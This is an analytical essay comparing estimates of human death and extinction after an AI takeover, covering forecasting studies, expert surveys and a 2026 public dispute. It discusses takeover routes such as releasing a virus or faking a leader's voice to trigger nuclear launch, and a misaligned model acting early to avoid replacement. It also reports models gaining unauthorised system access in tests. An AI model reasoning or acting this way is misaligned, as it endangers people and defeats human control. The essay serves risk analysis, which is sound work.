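Greenblatt's estimate depends heavily on the speculative idea that aliens or parallel worlds would compensate AI for sparing humans. In the same discussion, his guesses at the chance that AI would be kind enough to spare humans without compensation ranged from 35% to a little over 50%. Someone who accepts those guesses but gives no weight to such trades would put the chance of extinction from expansion alone at roughly 50–65%, instead of 15%.

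### Would slight concern survive in practice?

One commenter objected that a slight preference for something doesn't guarantee it a small share of the resources. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Even if saving Earth took only a billionth of the total resources, that could still be a whole galaxy, and an AI system might prefer another use of that galaxy to saving humans.

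Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which AI would give up a tiny fraction of its resources even if that fraction was large in absolute terms. People often care in this way. He thought that even those who try to do the most good overall would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The objection still exposes a gap in the argument, because AI might not choose to save humans even if doing so took only a tiny fraction of its resources.

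Another commenter put the chance that AI would care even a little about humans at 10–15% at most. As possible reasons for AI to care, the commenter gave 1% to suitable preferences from training, 1% to trade with humans in parallel worlds where alignment had succeeded, and 5–10% to dealings with aliens. Developers would have to get a lot of alignment right to make AI care about humans in the right way, and if they did, AI probably wouldn't have taken over.

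With only a 10–15% chance that AI cares about humans at all, Greenblatt's calculation would give at least an 85% chance that expansion alone wipes out humanity. Most of the gap between his 25% and near-certain extinction therefore comes from a single judgement about how likely AI is to care.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue the pessimistic side in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They doubt that AI would pick up preferences from everything it reads, since doing so may be a human quirk. Even if it did acquire a weak preference for "free people getting what they want", they think its other preferences would probably distort this one. Just as people who want to preserve nature might still remove mosquitoes that kill children, an AI that wanted to preserve humans might still want to change them.

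They add that the phrase could mean many things. For example, AI might grant every wish until someone wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or it might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals.

Soares gave a similar example in an earlier exchange with Christiano. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but he would rather spend the same money helping them become creatures who understood friendship if he could, though the fish might not appreciate the change.

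These examples give good reason to doubt that an AI that cared a little about people would give them a wonderful future. They are weaker evidence that everyone would die, because people survive in several of them, including the one in which they are stuck with the values of the 2020s. Greenblatt's definition of death narrows the disagreement further, since he would count people as dead if AI edited them beyond recognition. In his reply to the notes, Soares agreed with Greenblatt's most important conclusion, that a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future and at best keep humans as something like zoo animals.

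The argument from trade has a similar weakness. In the discussion under Redwood Research's notes, one participant pointed out that alien buyers might prefer stored copies of humans to living ones, perhaps out of curiosity. The AI might not yet know who the buyers were, and copies would keep more deals open. Greenblatt thought it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that humans considered as bad as death. He also expected that keeping people alive would take few more resources than storing copies. Neither side had evidence about what aliens would pay for.

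Christiano has taken a position close to Greenblatt's since at least 2023. Replying to Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), he guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth, and put the chance that a takeover killed billions closer to 50% than 99%. He also complained that the post poorly explained why the chance was 50% rather than 1%. Their 50% figures are not directly comparable, because Christiano's is the chance that billions die and Greenblatt's is the average share of humanity that dies.

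### Would killing people help AI take over?

If AI were only slightly more capable than humanity as a whole, people could still threaten it by launching missiles, sabotaging its equipment or building a rival. One of Greenblatt's critics thought that releasing a deadly virus would make the rest of a takeover much simpler, once there were enough robots to keep AI running. AI would not need a population to govern, as leaders of human coups usually do.

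Greenblatt replied that coups tend to kill surprisingly few people, partly because bloodshed provokes resistance, and he thought the same could apply to AI. A mass killing might fail and unite the survivors, whereas a system that waited could build up power until nobody could resist. He thought that killing people at the end of *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast of a takeover, made almost no difference to whether the AI won, and that killing them earlier would have hurt its chances. Human allies might also be useful to an AI for a time.

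A system can be patient only if it expects to be around later. Companies often replace AI models within about a year, which could push a misaligned model to act early, even if its chance of success were small and its methods violent. A model that had escaped its developers' control could wait. Waiting would also be riskier if several rogue systems were competing, since a rival might strike first.

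Another commenter thought nuclear war might be the quickest route. He suggested that an AI could imitate a leader's voice and order a launch, as long as it had robots and power supplies that would survive and let it rebuild. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity, with fewer than a billion deaths in the initial attack. The commenter accepted that his information about nuclear winter was out of date.

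Even when killing people helps an AI take over, killing everyone may add very little, as doubters in the 2022 tournament argued. This explains how Greenblatt can expect the takeover itself to kill 25% of humanity on average, yet give it only a 5% chance of causing extinction. Vermeer, in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), also argues that extinction would not be easy to cause. That difficulty is a good reason to expect survivors while the fighting lasts, but a weaker reason to expect them over the following 300 years, when AI would have full control of the planet and much more time.

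### Could AI kill only some of humanity?

A later critic of Greenblatt expected a takeover to kill either relatively few people or nearly everyone. Airliner accidents follow a similar pattern. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Few crashes happen at just the speed and angle that would kill half the passengers.

The critic also thought that people would fight back if the oceans started to boil, and that AI would exterminate them to end the threat unless they defeated it early. For billions to die and the rest to survive, AI would have to care enough about humans to avoid killing them during the takeover, but too little to mind killing billions afterwards. Hospitals, armies and power grids also tend to limit deaths until they fail, and then deaths can rise very quickly. The critic also doubted that AI would calculate the downsides of its actions so carefully,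 because current systems often misbehave in erratic ways.

| Outcome of superintelligence | Critic's probability |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny fraction of people kept as if in a zoo | 29% |
| Between 1% and 99% of people die | 8% |
| Fewer than 1% die | 63% |

Unlike Greenblatt's, these probabilities don't assume a takeover. If AI does take over, the critic expected about 89% of people to die. That figure can be reproduced by counting every outcome in the first two rows as a takeover, for a total of 37%, and assuming that half of humanity dies in the second:

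(29 + 8 × 0.5) ÷ 37 = about 89%

On this reading, a takeover has a 78% chance of ending in extinction or near-extinction (29 ÷ 37), about three times Greenblatt's figure. But this reading also requires assuming that every takeover would kill at least 1% of people, which rules out the almost bloodless takeovers that Greenblatt thinks are quite possible.

The air-crash comparison gives some reason to doubt intermediate outcomes, but it doesn't show which extreme is more likely. Greenblatt's 35% average could come from many takeovers that kill few people and some that kill nearly everyone, so it doesn't imply that about a third of people die in a typical case. The critic's best point is that people would resist, which undermines the idea that expansion could slowly kill billions of people while they did nothing.

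Resistance would also make violent and non-violent extinction harder to tell apart. Greenblatt classes deaths from construction that heats the planet as a side effect, but if people fought to stop that construction and AI killed them for it, their deaths would be deliberate.

### From takeover to violent extinction

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35% and mostly agrees with Greenblatt about what would follow. Multiplying the two sets of estimates gives a rough probability for each level of harm:

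| Outcome | Given a takeover | With a 35% chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 100% | 35% |
| Death of a randomly chosen person | 50% | about 18% |
| Extinction | 25% | about 9% |
| Extinction as a side effect of expansion | 15% | about 5% |
| Violent extinction | about 9% | about 3% |

The last two rows are parts of the 9% for extinction. The violent share includes both killing for power and killing out of an active wish to kill. It excludes cases in which AI alters people without killing them.

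Shlegeris's ten-year limit applies only to the takeover, so the 9% is the chance that AI takes over within a decade and humanity dies out in the following 300 years. The chance that everyone is dead ten years from now must be lower. The total risk of extinction from AI could be higher than 9%, because AI might take over later, or people might destroy themselves with it without any takeover.

These results also depend heavily on whether AI would care about people. If the chance that it would care at all is 10–15%, as the commenter estimates, at least 85% of takeovers would end in extinction. Shlegeris's 35% chance of a takeover would then imply about a 30% chance of extinction. Two people who agree on the chance of a takeover could still differ threefold on the chance of extinction.

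Other people also consider sudden, violent extinction much less likely than losing control. One participant in an online debate about p(doom) gave a single-digit probability to AI suddenly taking over and quickly killing everyone, but a higher one to extinction or disempowerment from any cause. A respondent to a small online poll gave AGI a 15% chance of causing mass death and a 60% chance of disempowering people without mass death. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is more worried about extinction. He gave it more than a 10% chance within a decade, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026).

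In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems people couldn't stop from eliminating humanity will want to do so. If they don't eliminate humanity, he gives a 30% chance that something else permanently limits its potential, such as a dictatorship, a nuclear war or a partly misaligned AI. That adds 24 percentage points (30% of the remaining 80%), for a total of 44%. Some of these outcomes could also involve mass death, so the 24% isn't the probability that people survive but lose control.

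Alexander's 20% for deliberate elimination is far above the 3% implied by Greenblatt and Shlegeris's estimates, partly because he doesn't limit his estimate to the next ten years. He also expects AI with different values to want to "eliminate or disempower" people, who would otherwise try to shape the future according to their own values. Greenblatt would class killing for that reason as killing to keep power, and he doubts that keeping power would usually require killing everyone. Alexander's argument also allows for disempowerment without killing, but his 20% is only for AI wanting to eliminate people.

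### Does the number of deaths change what people should do?

Greenblatt thinks that, on most people's views, it shouldn't matter much whether a takeover would kill 25% or 90% of humanity, or whether it would have a 10% or 90% chance of causing extinction. In all of these cases, humans lose control and the long-run future is probably much worse. In his reply to Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), Christiano similarly called takeover a serious and irreversible decision that would probably be a mistake even if billions didn't die.

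Their reasoning is convincing for deciding how much effort to put into preventing a takeover. If the chance of a takeover is 35%, as Shlegeris estimates, a randomly chosen person has about an 18% chance of dying in one if it kills half of humanity on average, and about a 32% chance if it kills 90%. Both risks are enormous, and preventing the takeover would remove either one. The case for prevention therefore holds even for someone who cares only about people alive today.

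This argument is less convincing to people who don't think disempowerment is especially bad. The poll participant who gave disempowerment a 60% chance would accept the development of AGI at any chance of doom below 80%, mainly because most of that doom was mild disempowerment. AI might still end poverty and ageing, and the participant also wanted a pause once AGI existed. If they came to believe that most takeovers kill everyone, their limit would presumably have to be much lower. This view may not be unusual, since about 80% of the 21 people who answered a question in the same poll about the meaning of "doom" didn't count disempowerment, but the sample is too small to tell us much about anyone else.

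The number of deaths could also affect which precautions are worth taking. Greenblatt notes that some measures might save lives in failed takeover attempts even if they couldn't prevent a takeover in the long run. Better defences against engineered diseases are one example. They would be worth more if AI was likely to kill people to gain power, but almost useless if the planet became too hot to live on.

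## Sceptics and worried experts who tried to resolve their disagreement

The 2022 tournament left superforecasters and AI experts about as far apart as they had started. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and more time. It asked 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI to work out together why they disagreed and what evidence would change their minds, a method called adversarial collaboration. At the end, the median sceptic gave a 0.12% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 20%.

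Rosenberg and colleagues defined existential catastrophe more narrowly than Ord does. Their definition covered only extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A permanent dictatorship over billions of people wouldn't count, and neither would an AI takeover that left a large and productive human population alive.

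### Eight weeks of argument

Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were subject experts. All 11 had taken part in the tournament, where they put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their forecasts well. To find worried participants, the institute looked for people likely to put the chance above 10%. It started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Because the institute picked people for their disagreement, the gap of about 20 percentage points doesn't measure how far apart experts are in general.

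The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. Sceptics first read *Most Important Century*, a series by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and most attended question sessions with AI risk experts. Everyone debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The institute turned the best into 33 questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and four that took about an hour.

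Over the two months, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this movement came from the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, but the group's mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

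Such stubbornness isn't unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether their own collaborations had changed their beliefs or their opponents'. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run studies together, whereas participants in the AI project could only exchange arguments and forecasts.

### How to score a crux

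A good crux has to be uncertain, and its answer has to make a difference. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will fall to 15.7%. Multiplying each answer's probability by the estimate it would lead to gives:

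35% × 28% + 65% × 15.7% = about 20%

The result has to match her present estimate. If it came to 23%, she should already be saying 23%. The question is useful because she expects to move a fair distance in one direction or the other, by 8 points if the answer is yes and 4.3 if it is no:

35% × 8 + 65% × 4.3 = about 5.6 points

The study measured this movement on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to changes between very small probabilities than a percentage-point scale would. Even so, people with very low estimates can't expect to move far. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can assign at most a 10% chance to later raising it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

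A crux can also bring two people closer together. The strongest one asked whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI could plan its own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. The study illustrates this with two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (worried) | Gap in points |
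|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Estimate if the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Estimate if the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Probability of yes | 15% | 31.5% | |

To calculate the expected gap, the researchers combined the two probabilities of yes into one of about 22.2%, using the geometric mean of the odds. A simple weighted average then gives:

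22.2% × 30.3 + 77.8% × 19.2 = about 21.7 points

Learning the answer should narrow the 22.7-point gap by about one point. Under the study's logarithmic scoring, the reduction is 1.2 points, or about 5% of the disagreement.

Even this small gain depends on using the combined probability. If we use Yael's own 31.5% instead, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because she can't expect evidence to lower her estimate on average. The expected gap shrinks only if Blake is at least partly right that such AI is less likely than she thinks.

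### What would change their minds

The table shows how likely each group thought several events were by 2030, and its median estimate of the chance of catastrophe if each event happened. Without assuming any of these events, the median was about 25% for the worried experts and 0.1% for the sceptics.

| Event by 2030 | Worried: chance | Worried: new estimate | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: new estimate |
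|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
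| AI solves one of a set of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

The METR question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a worried participant, counting its short and long versions together. Most of the expected agreement would come from a "no", which would make the worried group slightly less worried. A "yes" would make the median sceptic ten times as worried, but sceptics thought it very unlikely. Some worried participants thought a "yes" would show that dangerous AI was arriving sooner, while others would be reassured that testers had caught the problem.

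Among the questions for 2030, each group would learn most from seeing people who reason as it does change their minds. The median sceptic wouldn't move at all if the alignment researchers became less worried. The researchers probably won't halve their estimates by 2030, and if they don't, the worried participants would become more worried and the groups would move further apart. Giving more weight to like-minded people isn't necessarily blind loyalty, because if people whose judgement you trust change their minds, they have probably seen good evidence.

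The mathematical question was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, or any problem from David Hilbert's list or the Millennium Prize list that was still open in 2023. The sceptics thought this twice as likely as the worried group did. But neither group expected such a success to change its view of the risk much, so by their own forecasts the gap between them would barely narrow.

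The median participant in each group also said that several popular topics would make no difference, including mandatory testing of AI systems and US economic growth averaging at least 4% a year.

These conditional estimates are shaky. One question described a scenario in which AI causes two disasters, the second larger than the first. Worried participants' median estimate of existential catastrophe after such disasters was 37% when they had ten minutes to answer and 17% when they had an hour. The one-hour answers ranged from 6% to 90%. The institute also didn't ask how several surprising events together would change people's estimates. Near-term evidence as a whole could therefore close more than 5% of the gap, but adding up the results of the separate questions wouldn't give the total, because the events are connected.

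### Agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about milder disasters and a much longer period. "Severe harm" in the table below means that AI causes extinction, halves the human population or lowers average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10.

| Outcome | Worried | Sceptics | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 20 |
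| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 | 31 |
| Severe harm by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27 |
| Severe harm within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |

The size of the disagreement depends on both the severity of the harm and the deadline. If milder harms are included and the deadline stays at 2100, the ratio between the groups' estimates falls from 167 to less than five, but the gap in percentage points grows. That gap narrows only when the deadline moves a thousand years away. The worried group expected most of the danger before 2100. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm at 12% between 2100 and 2200 and 20% in the centuries after that, compared with the worried group's 3% and 1%.

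The thousand-year figures are less exact than they look. They were calculated by subtracting each group's median probability of no severe harm from 100%. Adding the medians for the three periods instead gives about 39% for the worried group and 40% for the sceptics, making the sceptics' figure the higher one. Most of the evidence that anyone can forecast well covers events within two years. The similar totals are therefore better evidence that sceptics take AI's long-term dangers seriously than that either figure is right.

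The groups disagreed most about extinction. The worried group's median probability that AI would intentionally cause it by 2100 was 12%, while the sceptics' was 0.02%. For AI causing it unintentionally, the medians were 3% and 0.01%. The worried group therefore considered deliberate extinction four times as likely as accidental extinction. Greenblatt also considered the danger high, but he thought extinction was more likely to result from industrial expansion than from deliberate killing.

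Both groups generally expected powerful AI to arrive by 2100, but they disagreed about how fast its influence would grow. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people's mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant gave 88%. The institute also asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the 11 sceptics answering "never".

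The sceptics argued that the last few per cent of tasks might be important and hard to automate, and that robots would lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not use it widely, compared with 4% from the worried group. Worried participants replied that AI could act through computers and human helpers without robots, and could speed up its own development. If powerful AI arrives in the next few years, one of the sceptics' main arguments, that 2100 is too soon for AI to become capable of killing everyone, will be much weaker. They could still argue that people would keep AI under control or that it would have no reason to kill them.

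### Why the arguments didn't persuade

Misunderstanding seems to explain little of the disagreement. After the project, both groups listed the best arguments for each side, and their lists mostly matched. Worried participants knew that sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard, and sceptics knew that worried participants considered alignment unsolved and expected competition to make companies careless.

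The sceptics' lists left out one of the worried group's main arguments, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics themselves argued the reverse, that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out, and three of them named this as their main disagreement with the worried group. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that understanding an argument deeply may require more than being able to summarise it, and may take longer.

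The groups' differing trust in long theoretical arguments explains more of their disagreement. An agreed theoretical solution to alignment would lower the median worried participant's estimate from 25% to 2% but leave the median sceptic's unchanged. Sceptics wanted to see AI seek power or deceive people before they became much more worried. Yet sceptics also relied on a chain of reasoning when they multiplied the probabilities of the steps to extinction and got a tiny number. Soares made the same complaint about Carlsmith's premises. The groups also differed partly in whether they treated survival or disaster as the default.

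These defaults reflected different views of how the world changes. The sceptics started from humanity's long survival and the slow spread of most new technology. The worried group started from the many species, including large mammals on most continents, that died out after humans arrived. Neither comparison fits AI well. Humanity's survival so far is little evidence of how we would fare alongside something more intelligent, but people are building AI and can test it first, which the extinct species could not do with humans.

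Each group thought the burden of proof was on the other. Both agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone, while the worried group thought it was that people would go on living safely beside machines much smarter than themselves.

CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* gives the example of a six-sided die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is 1/6 if you count only the known star, and 4/6 if you count every side that could have one. Someone who wants proof of danger will tend towards the lower figure, and someone who wants proof of safety towards the higher one. Neither is a best guess, because that depends on how likely the three uncertain sides are to have stars.

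A burden of proof makes more sense for policy than for forecasting. A government can reasonably require a company to show that its product is safe, even if the product probably is safe. Some sceptics seemed to accept this distinction. One described a 1% risk as high, and another thought a 1% chance that AI would kill 60% of humanity warranted the same response as a 25% chance.

The study supports this account of the disagreement only indirectly. The researchers inferred participants' broader views from their comments and from what would change their minds, and didn't check whether the groups reasoned the same way about subjects other than AI. The groups also weren't uniform. For example, ten of the 22 participants thought that extremely fast economic growth would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four expected no effect.

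### AI as a tool or an agent

Field's survey of 111 AI experts found a similar divide in how they thought about AI. Those who thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that users could always turn it off and that the catastrophic risks were overstated. Others saw AI as an agent that might become uncontrollable. Experts who expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation were more likely to say that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

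Field calls these two distinct worldviews, but the evidence shows only that certain beliefs tend to go together, not that experts fall into two separate camps. Many could hold a mixture of both. In the survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% also thought people generally overstated those risks.

The survey gives more support than the institute's project to the idea that sceptics lack information. Only 21% of respondents said they knew at least "a fair amount" about instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives AI a reason to seek power and protect itself. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. According to the survey's abstract, only 21% had heard of the term, but this understates how many recognised it. Experts could also hold the idea without knowing its name, since 51% expected advanced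 AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

People who knew the term better were less likely to think that others overstated the risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Worry may also have led people to learn the term, rather than the reverse.

Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts to read: three warnings about advanced technology and an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions hardly changed, and the data weren't enough to show that any text had an effect. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the institute's sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and barely changed their views either. Unfamiliarity with the subject may explain why some AI researchers dismiss the danger, but it can't explain much of the gap between the institute's sceptics and the worried experts.

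The two samples have different weaknesses. The institute studied 22 people closely, but chose them for their opposing views. Field surveyed a broader group, mostly people who had published at a leading machine learning conference, but about 10% of the 1,090 people contacted replied. Of the 111 respondents, 24 dropped out before the final third of the survey. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the work, so their answers are weak evidence of what safety researchers in general believe.

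## The 2026 dispute over a ten per cent chance of extinction

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was right, and that he put the chance at more than 10% "within the next decade". Coxon's post passed 150 million views within days, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* (2026).

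Unlike many people who give a p(doom), Hubinger specified both an outcome and a deadline. Journalists and critics still confused his estimate with others for different outcomes and periods.

### What the researchers said

Coxon gave no probability of his own. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon did not call it fake. Researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

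Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. In a follow-up quoted in Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, he said the risk from present models was low, but he was worried about superintelligence that might emerge as AI systems improved themselves.

His estimate therefore combines the chance that superintelligence arrives within ten years with the chance that it then kills everyone, and he didn't give the two separately. To use invented figures, if he thought its arrival was 80% likely, an overall risk of 10% would mean that superintelligence had a 12.5% chance of killing everyone once it arrived. If he thought arrival was 30% likely, that chance would be 33%. "Kill all humans" also doesn't specify whether the killing would be deliberate or a side effect.

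Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", perhaps in the next few years, and that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed the whole sentence, but *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) left out the words in brackets. A permanent dictatorship might count as a similarly bad outcome, so Marks was not necessarily talking only about extinction.

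### The public reaction

Researchers had resigned over safety before. Fortune (2026) counts at least five notable departures or joint statements since 2023, including a July letter in which employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. This time, a serving head of alignment research publicly agreed with Coxon. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies from Coxon's colleagues more shocking than the resignation.

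The warning was easier to believe because models from OpenAI and Anthropic had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests that summer. These incidents are evidence that AI agents can do harmful things nobody asked them to do, but they provide little evidence about whether AI could or would kill everyone.

Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's chief technology officer, dismissed the warning as a "doom loop" and said the free market, industry cooperation and work with government could reduce the harm. The AI researcher Gary Marcus considered cyberattacks and disinformation serious risks but knew of no realistic way for AI to kill all humans. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, wanted Anthropic to postpone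 its planned stock market listing until someone had investigated the claims.

Critics suspected that the companies were exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations or to invite regulation that would favour them. Coxon replied in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he had left before any of his equity vested and had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. This is a good defence of Coxon, but it doesn't cover colleagues who stayed. Still, a company seems unlikely to raise its valuation by telling investors that it has no plan for its central safety problem.

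### How "within the next decade" became "by 2030"

*10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) gets both the source and the date of the estimate wrong in its title. The estimate was Hubinger's, and it ran to about 2036. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger correctly but then describes his figure as the chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. Both writers may have combined his number with Coxon's phrase "by the end of the decade". The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* keeps the two separate and notes that Hubinger's forecast covered a longer period.

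If the risk were spread evenly over the ten years, a 10% chance by September 2036 would mean about a 4% chance by the end of 2030. The mistaken deadline therefore more than doubles the estimate for those first years. Hubinger didn't say how he thinks the risk is spread over the decade, so his own estimate for 2030 could be higher or lower than 4%.

"More than 10%" is also a minimum. Someone who put the chance at 11% or 60% could have written it, so reports of "a 10% chance" give the low end of the range he stated.

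### Lists that mix levels

Dario Amodei's estimate causes even more confusion. His range of 10–25% covers civilisation-scale disasters, including those caused by people misusing AI. Asked for his p(doom) in Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they would go "really, really well". These add up to 100%, which leaves no room for outcomes in between, so he probably wasn't offering a careful forecast.

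Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of extinction and lists Amodei's 10–25% under it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* presents his 25%, alongside Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% for extinction, as support for Hubinger's position. Amodei's probability of extinction could be anywhere from zero to 25%, so his answer doesn't imply that Anthropic's chief executive thinks extinction more likely than its head of alignment science does, though a reader could easily conclude that.

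| Person | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI kills everyone | By the end of the decade | None given |
| Marks | Extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | Perhaps the next few years | None given |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% |
| Hinton, 2026 | Human extinction | None reported | 10% is "not unreasonable" |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
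| Christiano, September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | Three years | 15% |

Some entries in p(doom) lists aren't estimates. Holden Karnofsky is often listed at "10–90%", but in 2022 he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone whose probability of an AI takeover fell outside that range, assuming that transformative AI came very soon. Hinton gave two figures in 2024, above 50% as his own impression and 10–20% after taking other people's views into account.

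Broad definitions make it easy to mix estimates of different outcomes. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, class extinction, permanent disempowerment and an unremovable totalitarian regime together as existential risks. By that definition, Christiano's 46% for a ruined future belongs in the same list as Hubinger's 10%, even though Christiano was not estimating extinction. Grey and Segerie also define the next level down, catastrophic risk, broadly enough to include anything that affects about a tenth of humanity, so mass unemployment could qualify. In the forecasting studies, a catastrophe must kill a tenth of humanity.

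### What 10% a decade means by 2100

A constant 10% risk of extinction per decade would compound to about 54% by 2100, so one person could estimate 10% for the next decade and another 54% for the rest of the century without disagreeing.

Few people expect the risk to stay constant, though. If the main danger is the first superintelligence, and people align it, the total risk by 2100 might be only slightly above 10%. If AI systems keep getting stronger and people have to get lucky with each generation, the total could be well above 54%. Hubinger's worry about self-improvement suggests that the risk is concentrated around one period, but he gave no figure for later decades.

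The probability of extinction by 2100 can't be lower than the probability by 2036, however, because the longer period includes the shorter one, so estimates with different horizons can sometimes be compared. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 3% for extinction by 2100, and Hubinger's probability for the same period must be at least three times that.

Some recent forecasts conflict with Hubinger's even more clearly. The economist Tim Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems forecast disasters caused by AI. These systems put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Killing everyone by 2036 would also mean killing a billion people by 2050, so Hubinger must give more than 10% to an outcome that the AI systems put below 5%. The median expert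 on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel also gave 5% for a similar death toll by 2050, even assuming rapid progress. Different definitions can't explain either gap, so Hubinger does think the danger is greater than these forecasters do.

### The case against giving a number

Many critics objected to giving any percentage. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that a probability from an alignment specialist sounds like an expert measurement, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Epidemiologists advising on COVID-19, by contrast, could study earlier outbreaks. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and thinks averaging many hunches doesn't improve them.

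Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had made a fuller version of this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). A forecast can rest on similar past cases, a well-tested theory, or the judgement of people with a good record of such forecasts. They argued that there are no past cases of extinction from AI, no agreed model of it, and no way to show who is good at predicting it.

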